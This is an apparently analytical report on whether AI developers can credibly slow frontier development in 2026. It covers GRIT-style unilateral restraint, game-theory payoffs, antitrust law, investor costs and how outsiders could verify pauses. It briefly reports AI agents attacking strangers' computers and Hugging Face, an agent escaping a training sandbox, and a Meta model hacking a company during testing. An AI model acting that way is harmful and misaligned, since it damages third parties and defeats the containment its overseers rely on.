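Both companies announced their pauses only after stopping, and both had just had accidents. A developer whose agents have attacked strangers' computers has good reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do, so rivals could learn little from either pause about how the company would behave without a recent accident.

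### The promise of 12 September

Anthropic's next step was more like an initiative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about control, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

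Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require the other frontier developers to do the same.

Dario Amodei's rivals answered his essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed ninety minutes later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators,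 according to the news agency ANI.

That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they had only wanted regulation that suited them or an election-season stunt.

### From September to the share sale

OpenAI did stop again that month, but after another accident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for training, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

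Anthropic kept its promise. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by November the company had given employee-like access to METR and SecureBio, which assess AI risks, and to the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) says METR's researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down, and Anthropic's willingness to invite it is mildly reassuring. But according to Tech Trenches, METR had begun its review on 12 August, a month before the essay, so Amodei, like Kennedy in June 1963, was partly announcing something already under way.

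In October the AI-safety campaigner Nathan Calvin published a list of nine things Anthropic had done that looked like racing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) mentions computing deals worth $500 billion, a secret chip-design team and quiet changes to Anthropic's safety commitments. Calvin added that if OpenAI had done the same, Anthropic's employees would have called it proof of greed. Amodei replied with his own list of nine decisions that had lost the company money or time. The largest, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), was keeping Mythos from the public from February to June. During that time Anthropic shared it with a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against hacking.

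The Mythos delay was longer than any Anthropic has announced since. But it applied to release, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have used it to invite restraint from others. Osgood wanted each step explained beforehand as part of a policy, and a rival could easily have taken this delay for ordinary caution about one product.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November. On 30 November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which sketched a law for frontier AI and described a delay already under way at the company. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company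 would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough.

Anthropic's six-week pause delays the start of training for a model that doesn't yet exist. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. That pause has no end date. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. Some headlines confused these measures and said that Anthropic had paused the release of its next model for six weeks.

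Customers can still use everything already on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Tech Trenches dates Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and its launch of new versions of Fable and Mythos to 9 November. So the pause in releases either began after 9 November or doesn't apply to updates like these.

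Anthropic's last measure is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep AI's work on its own successors from accelerating out of control.

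Amodei called the 14-day wait an "experiment" in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He described the voluntary measures as a whole as "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise over time. These terms let Anthropic drop the wait without breaking a promise, which makes the step safer to take but less convincing to a rival.

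Other measures would be slower to undo. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). Better security protects Anthropic's business as well as the public, so the fixes are weak evidence of restraint. The staff transfers are stronger evidence because many of these people had been building more capable models.

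### OpenAI's statement the same day

A few hours later OpenAI published a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman favoured measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

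Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They cited the September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost". They were describing the trust problem from the assurance game, in which OpenAI is a player. But they announced no new pause. They gave no figure for the first limit, named nobody to check it, and proposed no penalty for exceeding it, as Constantin points out.

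The statement doesn't mention Anthropic or its delay. It also builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI may have chosen the day in response to Amodei, but it was already working on the proposal.

OpenAI's one concrete step was to publish its perplexity scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive. This gives rivals information about how fast OpenAI is progressing, but it isn't restraint, so it doesn't count as reciprocation.

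### Scoring the steps

The table scores each act against Osgood's main rules. "None reported" means that news coverage of the act mentions no invitation.

| Act in 2026 | Announced beforehand | Invitation to rivals | Done whatever others did | Outsiders can check it | Reversible | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | No | None reported | Yes | No | Yes | None |
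| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | No | None reported | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Anthropic admits evaluators, from September | Yes | Yes, through governments | Yes | Partly, from their reports | Yes | Words: a pledge from Altman, support from Musk and Hassabis |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing, September | No | Only in November, as a case for shared rules | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No | None reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
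| Anthropic pauses new releases, autumn | No | By example | Yes | Mostly | Yes | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Reportedly, in a share prospectus | By example, and through a proposed law | Yes | No | Yes, but not the lost time | Words at most |
| Anthropic waits 14 days, from November | Yes | By example, and through a proposed law | Yes | Only from inside | Yes | None |
| OpenAI publishes perplexity, November | No | Yes, to adopt a shared measure | Yes | Partly | No | None |

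Both companies score well for acting without waiting for each other, which for Anthropic is a change from June. They score poorly on verification. Outsiders can check a halted release fairly easily by seeing whether the model is on sale, but only a company's staff and the people they let in can see its training schedule.

The invitations also differ from Osgood's, which left the form of the reply open. Amodei asked governments to make rivals take the same step as Anthropic, and OpenAI asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment as OpenAI. Neither statement gives much indication that another kind of restraint, such as buying fewer chips, would count as a reply.

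Anthropic followed GRIT's advice on persistence more closely. Its rivals had answered the September commitment mostly with words, but in November Anthropic took further steps of different kinds. Osgood recommended this, but he did not recommend taking larger risks before anyone had reciprocated, and postponing a model is probably riskier than admitting evaluators.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top" rather than GRIT, and it relies on a different mechanism. Osgood expected restraint to change what the rival believes about the initiator, while Amodei expects it to change what the rival gains by racing, because skilled recruits and some customers prefer a responsible company. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always take more interest in those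 practices soon afterward.

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the report, B gets 4 if it races while A holds back and 3 if it holds back too. Suppose B also loses recruits and customers worth *r* if it races while A visibly holds back. B then gets 4 − *r* by racing, so it does better to hold back if *r* is more than 1. This is true even if B doesn't trust A or share its worries, as long as recruits and customers care whether B races.

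Amodei bases his claim that *r* is large enough on his own recollection of hiring, but a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Copying a published safety technique is also easier than postponing a model. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, as Tech Trenches notes, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. If investors did reward the delay, rivals would have a selfish reason to copy it, which would help Amodei's strategy. But the delay would also be weaker as a costly signal of concern for safety, since a company with no such concern would have wanted the same reward.

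### Google, Meta and xAI

Google agreed with Amodei in September and then released models quickly. Freedom Bunker counts four new models in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases give Anthropic no sign of restraint to respond to, though they don't prove that Google was training at full speed, since it may have finished pretraining the models before Hassabis wrote his reply.

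Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic about slowing down. In mid-September he implied that the industry didn't need to, and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta had its own reasons for caution, having disclosed in August that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test.

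Musk's endorsement remains xAI's clearest reply to Anthropic. At the end of September, xAI, Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a White House accord in which all five promised to police themselves. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it is a joint promise, and there are no reports that xAI, Google or Meta has slowed its training because of it.

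So far, no developer is known to have delayed its own work in response to a rival's delay. OpenAI disclosed a pause in August, and Anthropic disclosed one two weeks later. OpenAI paused again in September, and Anthropic postponed pretraining in November. A political scientist coding these as event data could easily score them as reciprocity based on the dates alone. But both companies gave safety reasons of their own, and neither said it was responding to the other. They were also facing similar accidents and political pressure, which could have produced the same sequence even if they had ignored each other.

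It is too early to treat the rivals' silence since 30 November as a refusal. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, but the United States took seven months to join the Soviet nuclear test halt of 1958.

### Is it marketing?

Tech Trenches argues that the November delay was mainly publicity. According to the post, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already told investors that the company had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month, and listed the delay as a business risk. After the company went public, Amodei presented the delay as leadership. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough to begin pretraining.

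A reader on the forum LessWrong raised the same doubt in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asking whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller research continues and will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

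However, the prospectus is also evidence against the critics. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Another LessWrong reader expected an employee to expose the company if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. The risk of penalties or exposure makes a false claim less likely, but it doesn't show how much the delay slowed Anthropic down.

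January will be a better test. If Anthropic extends the delay after a rival has released a stronger model, the extension will be hard to explain as marketing. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will have learned very little, because a sincere company and a cynical one could both do that.

### Is it a bid for favourable rules?

Others suspect that Anthropic wants laws that only rich companies can afford to obey. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said established developers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asked who would supervise officials with the power to shut AI down.

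These suspicions grew in October, when critics learned that Anthropic had been promoting a bill in Congress that would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. As Tech Trenches describes the leaked draft, the government could have asked a court to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic official then said the company would revise the part about state laws.

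The law that Amodei outlined in November is stricter. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, regulators could block models they found too dangerous, and states could go further. The law would exempt most start-ups because it would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still face costs that Anthropic can bear more easily.

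Sacks's dare was a sensible test of the companies' motives. A company that only wants to burden its rivals has little reason to slow itself first, and Anthropic says it has now done so. But the test isn't conclusive, because a company might accept a six-week delay in exchange for a law that protected it for years.

### Is it too little?

Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race to superintelligence, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he changed that to 85 km/h. He supposes that, once AI is improving itself, Claude might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days.

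Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that safety requires slowing down for many years, and therefore an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China they were serious, and resume it slowly if China refused to negotiate.

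An advocate of GRIT could reply that a first step should be small because it is meant to prompt a rival to respond. This argument would be more persuasive if Anthropic had said what it would do next if a rival also slowed down. Anthropic has said that it may extend the delay if its own safety work falls short, but that condition doesn't depend on what rivals do.

Amodei answers that stopping is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on LessWrong, gave a version of this argument with numbers. If Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds powerful AI first, but only 60% when someone else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

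The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. If Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 65%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than five percentage points whoever wins, it would do better to stop. Each of its rivals can make the same calculation about itself and conclude that it is the one company that shouldn't stop.

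## Whether a company can afford to slow down first

A company that delays an AI model may lose customers, researchers and investors to its rivals, whereas a government that delays a weapon keeps its citizens and its tax revenue.

A company also lacks the nuclear deterrent that protected Osgood's initiator. Its closest equivalent is its lead, which is short. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay like Anthropic's uses up nearly half of its lead.

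### What a delay of weeks puts at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*. If Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks, it would lose growth because later models would arrive six weeks late. It would keep its current sales, about $7.8 billion over six weeks at the third-quarter rate, because customers would go on paying for the models it already sells.

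If Anthropic's revenue kept growing twelvefold a year, a six-week delay in that growth would reduce revenue in every later quarter by about 25%. If revenue only doubled each year, the reduction would be about 8%. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic can keep improving its current models. But they leave out the loss from customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never come back.

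Anthropic has the cash to survive a short delay. It raised a record $81.3 billion in its November IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Further share sales brought the total to nearly $120 billion. But it is still unprofitable and has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. It would presumably still owe this money if it delayed training from November to January.

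Investors could be harder to satisfy than creditors. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, a price that makes sense only if investors expect very fast growth to continue. The shares fell about 10% on their second day of trading, without any news of a slowdown, because investors were selling AI stocks in general. Employees who own shares also lose money when the price falls, so a company could lose staff as well as capital during a long decline.

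So far, investors seem willing to accept a six-week delay, but nobody has tested how they would react to six months. Anthropic's prospectus had warned them that safety measures might slow it relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The shares rose on the day Amodei described the delay.

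OpenAI has avoided this pressure for now. In September it said it wouldn't go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But it may go public in 2027, and the Hindustan Times article argues that Anthropic's success increases the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly.

### A benefit shared with rivals

The company that slows down pays the whole cost of its delay, but every company gains if the industry becomes safer. In an invented example, a disaster would cost each of five companies $80 billion, and a delay by any one of them makes the disaster five percentage points less likely. The delay is therefore worth $4 billion to each company. If it costs $8 billion, the company that delays ends up $4 billion worse off, while its four rivals each gain $4 billion. If all five delay and the reductions in risk add up, each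 pays $8 billion for a benefit worth $20 billion.

Suppose the disaster would also cost the public $1 trillion. A government responsible for its citizens' safety would add $50 billion to the benefit of each delay, which would make the choice easy. A company counts harm to the public only as far as it expects to pay damages, lose customers or face new rules, unless its owners care about the public for other reasons.

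Some accidents mostly hurt the company that causes them, so it can benefit from preventing them even if its rivals do nothing. The pauses that followed the summer's break-ins are an example. A company has less reason to slow down over a danger that the whole industry creates.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what rivals did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

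Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic reasoned similarly in June, writing that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one.

The pledge was a unilateral initiative that lasted nearly two and a half years, and rivals copied parts of it. OpenAI published a comparable framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. But in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. By February 2026 Anthropic had also made its restraint depend on what its competitors did. Both companies acted like players in an assurance game who no longer expected the others to hold back.

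Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but it also suited the company. The pledge would have barely constrained Anthropic as long as its safeguards kept up, so if the company had been confident that they would, it would have had little reason to drop the pledge. Rivals have now seen Anthropic abandon a public promise, so they have less reason to believe its next one.

Yet later that year Anthropic slowed some of its training without a pledge and without waiting for a rival to do the same. The size of the commitment may explain the difference. A pause until safeguards are adequate could last for years, while a company can roughly estimate the cost of a six-week delay, even if it later extends the delay. Osgood recommended small steps for much the same reason.

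### Whether caution pays for itself

Amodei argues in "Race to the Top" that companies have a reason to go first despite the disadvantages, because recruits and customers reward responsible companies. Amodei compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a company gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If B races while A visibly holds back, B loses recruits and customers worth *r*. The previous section included only that loss, but those recruits and customers may move to A, in which case A gets *r* and B gets 4 − *r*.

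- If *r* is above 2, A does better by holding back than by racing, even if B never responds.
- If *r* is between 1 and 2, A loses by going first, but B then does better by holding back too, and both end up with 3.
- If *r* is below 1, A loses and B keeps racing.

In the middle case A can afford to go first if B responds before A's losses add up.

Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Given this support among staff, a company that slows down may lose fewer researchers than its managers fear. But the signatories asked for a mechanism that would cover everyone, and signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs.

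Customers are less likely to reward a delay. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models to write software. They benefit if a model is secure and does what they ask, so rivals have a commercial reason to copy those improvements. A later release just leaves customers with an older model for longer.

One large customer has already punished Anthropic for restraint. The Fudan University analysis recounts that in early 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove contract terms barring the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. On 1 May the department announced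 agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

This dispute was about how the government could use AI, not how fast anyone should build it, and Anthropic's total revenue still grew sharply. But it shows that a rival can gain by taking work that a more restrained company refuses. The race to the top probably works for practices that customers want for themselves, but there is much less reason to think it will make rivals postpone their models.

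### When slowing down together breaks the law

Companies could limit these costs by slowing down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Supreme Court applies the act only to unreasonable restraints, which judges identify with two tests. They condemn some agreements automatically, including price-fixing and bare agreements among competitors to restrict output. They judge other collaborations by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

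A court might treat a pact to slow AI development as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight contrasts such a pact with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it leaves each company free to race.

Companies that agree with each other to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges, but the court refused to accept as a defence the idea that competition itself was unsafe.

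Each company can still decide on its own to slow down. A second company can notice this and slow down too without breaking the Sherman Act, as long as the two haven't agreed to do so. GRIT's exchange of separate steps is therefore lawful in principle, though the companies may have to persuade a judge that they had no agreement.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei, for example, said that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Altman and Musk joined Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Altman promised to admit evaluators as Anthropic had. The case still looks weak, since admitting evaluators doesn't restrict output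 and no developer is known to have slowed down because another did. But even a weak case is expensive to fight, and a defendant who loses pays three times the damage.

### Whether GRIT's invitation is lawful

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can act against a company for inviting rivals to collude, even if none of them accept. Its statute forbids "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC has long treated such invitations as one.

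In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis Communications over conduct uncomfortably close to GRIT. Valassis and one rival printed nearly all the coupon booklets that came with American newspapers, and the two were in a price war. On a 2004 conference call with investment analysts, the head of Valassis announced a higher minimum price. He said he expected the rival's response soon, and Valassis would go back to its old strategy if the rival kept pursuing its customers. The FTC didn't claim that the rival had agreed to anything. It brought a similar case against the truck-rental company U-Haul in 2010, partly over remarks on a call with investors. Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory in either case.

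Valassis had publicly announced a restraining step, invited its rival to respond, and kept the option of reversing it, all of which are part of GRIT in Bunn's summary. An AI company could point out that it wanted safety, not higher prices, and that it left the form of the response open. The second point would probably help more, because a vague hope that others will be careful is less likely to look like an offer than a request to match a particular delay.

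The legal risk therefore depends on the wording. An AI company takes little risk by announcing its own delay and giving its reasons. It can also ask Congress to restrain the whole industry, because the Supreme Court protects attempts to persuade the government even when the resulting law would reduce competition. It takes much more risk if it offers to extend its delay by six weeks if a rival also delays. Private talks with a rival about training dates would be riskier still, because they could lead to an agreement.

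Under GRIT, though, the initiator wants its rival to know that restraint will lead to more restraint, and a company's lawyers would want to remove that message. This may partly explain why Anthropic tied any extension of its November delay to its own safety work and addressed its requests to governments.

### Waivers, guidance and standards bodies

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

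FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want an antitrust exemption as well as new regulations, because the regulations could keep out newcomers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind such an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

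Several people who have enforced antitrust law think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

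They are probably right about sharing safety information. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical details of cyber threats. But the Mondaq article notes that this doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since sharing findings about dangerous behaviour is much safer legally than agreeing to limit the pace of development.

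The government could clarify the law without granting an exemption. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Antitrust Division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Neither guidelines nor a letter would prevent private lawsuits like the one the four consumers brought.

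In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI safety. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

Another suggested a standards body, which could help GRIT in particular. The body might publish tests that a model should pass before its developer trains a more capable one, and each company would decide for itself whether to adopt them. Rivals would have a conspicuous limit of the kind Schelling recommended without negotiating it with each other. But large companies could still use the body to set tests that newcomers would fail, and the antitrust problem would return if companies agreed among themselves to obey it.

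Congress could remove the antitrust risk more completely by exempting a defined kind of agreement from both government and private lawsuits, or by requiring every developer to slow down, so that companies wouldn't need an agreement. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. It guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the more lenient rule of reason and can limit the damages they pay, but it wasn't designed for agreements to develop less.

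### Whether restraint needs a law

In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei argues that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above support his argument. Recruits and customers can reward restraint only if at least one company visibly holds back, but a fine applies even when every company is racing. A fine worth more than 2 makes each company better off holding back whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other or go first.

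The American Conservative article also raises the suspicion that costly rules would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, but that doesn't show that voluntary restraint would work instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be sensible to start with American regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

The companies' conduct in 2026 shows that they can take some steps without a law. They paused training after accidents, and Anthropic let in outside evaluators, a step that Holland & Knight notes doesn't require competitors to coordinate. Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

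The cost of a slowdown compounds as it gets longer. On the assumptions used earlier for six weeks, a six-month delay would reduce revenue in every later quarter by about 29% if revenue doubled each year, and by about 71% at Anthropic's recent rate of growth. A company might accept that if its rivals were delayed too, but its investors probably wouldn't if it were the only one delayed. The claim that commercial restraint needs legislation is therefore too strong for delays of a few weeks but probably right for delays of many months. A unilateral step can still be useful before legislation passes, because Congress may take longer to pass a law than a developer takes to train its next model.

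## Whether outsiders can tell that an AI developer has slowed down

Until Congress passes a law, nobody has the authority to check a developer's claim that it has slowed down, so its rivals must judge from what they can see. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked how governments and companies can credibly reveal their intentions about AI and assess each other's. Its answer was costly signals, which CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes as pledges or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial harm.

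A company is penalized for breaking a promise to slow down only if somebody notices. Suppose it would gain $1 billion by secretly continuing work it had promised to pause, and would lose $4 billion if exposed. It would expect to lose money by breaking the promise only if the chance of exposure were above one in four.

Outsiders can also miss real restraint. In one of the study's cases, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a rush of competing products. The study treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as a costly signal. But few people outside the company could have received that signal at the time, because few knew Claude existed.

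### What each kind of restraint leaves visible

| Restraint | Who could see it | How soon | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped release | Anyone who expected the model | On the missed date | Nothing secret |
| Idle or redirected computing cluster | Staff, the data-centre operator, perhaps the power company | Hours or days | Which jobs the chips are running |
| Delayed pretraining run | Staff and evaluators; others only when a model is late | At once inside, months later outside | Schedules and records of large jobs |
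| Limit on using a model for research | Staff and evaluators who can read usage records | Days | Research projects and methods |

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability", or how hard it is to send a signal without performing the act behind it, among the things that decide what a signal means. A skipped release is hard to fake in one sense, because a company can't sell a model to the public while withholding it. But the company can announce a weak model in order to cancel it, sell the same abilities a month later under another name, or keep using the withheld model in its own research.

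A pause is much harder to detect when the company redirects the cluster to other work. If it stops a pretraining run, it can use the same chips to serve customers or to train an existing model further, and the building looks the same from outside. A company could also fake a pause by leaving one cluster idle and renting another elsewhere.

A delayed pretraining run would eventually delay a model's release, but outsiders would notice only if they knew when the model was due. They could also look for a slowdown in the overall trend. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives each model a single capability score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in March 2026, a gain of about 1.7 points every six weeks. But the uncertainty range for one model between them, GPT-5.3 Codex, runs from 153.70 to 159.65, almost six points. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would be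 too small to detect within that range. At the same rate of progress, a delay would have to last about five months to equal the width of the range.

Smaller experiments can recover part of the lost time. Suppose research cuts the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, or by about 12% in six weeks. A training run that would have taken 90 days if it started in November then takes about 79 days if it starts in January, and the model is finished 31 days late instead of 42. New chips delivered during the delay would shorten it further.

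Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research is the hardest of these restraints for outsiders to check. The company decides when training has ended, so its researchers could use an almost finished version before then unless the rule covers that too. They could also label capability work as safety research, which is exempt, or hold their experiments and run them all on the fifteenth day.

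A breach is more likely to leak when more people know about it. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A secret pretraining run known to 200 people would then have an 87% chance of being exposed, while a breach of the 14-day rule by a dozen researchers would have only an 11% chance. Both figures may be too high for a company whose employees own its shares.

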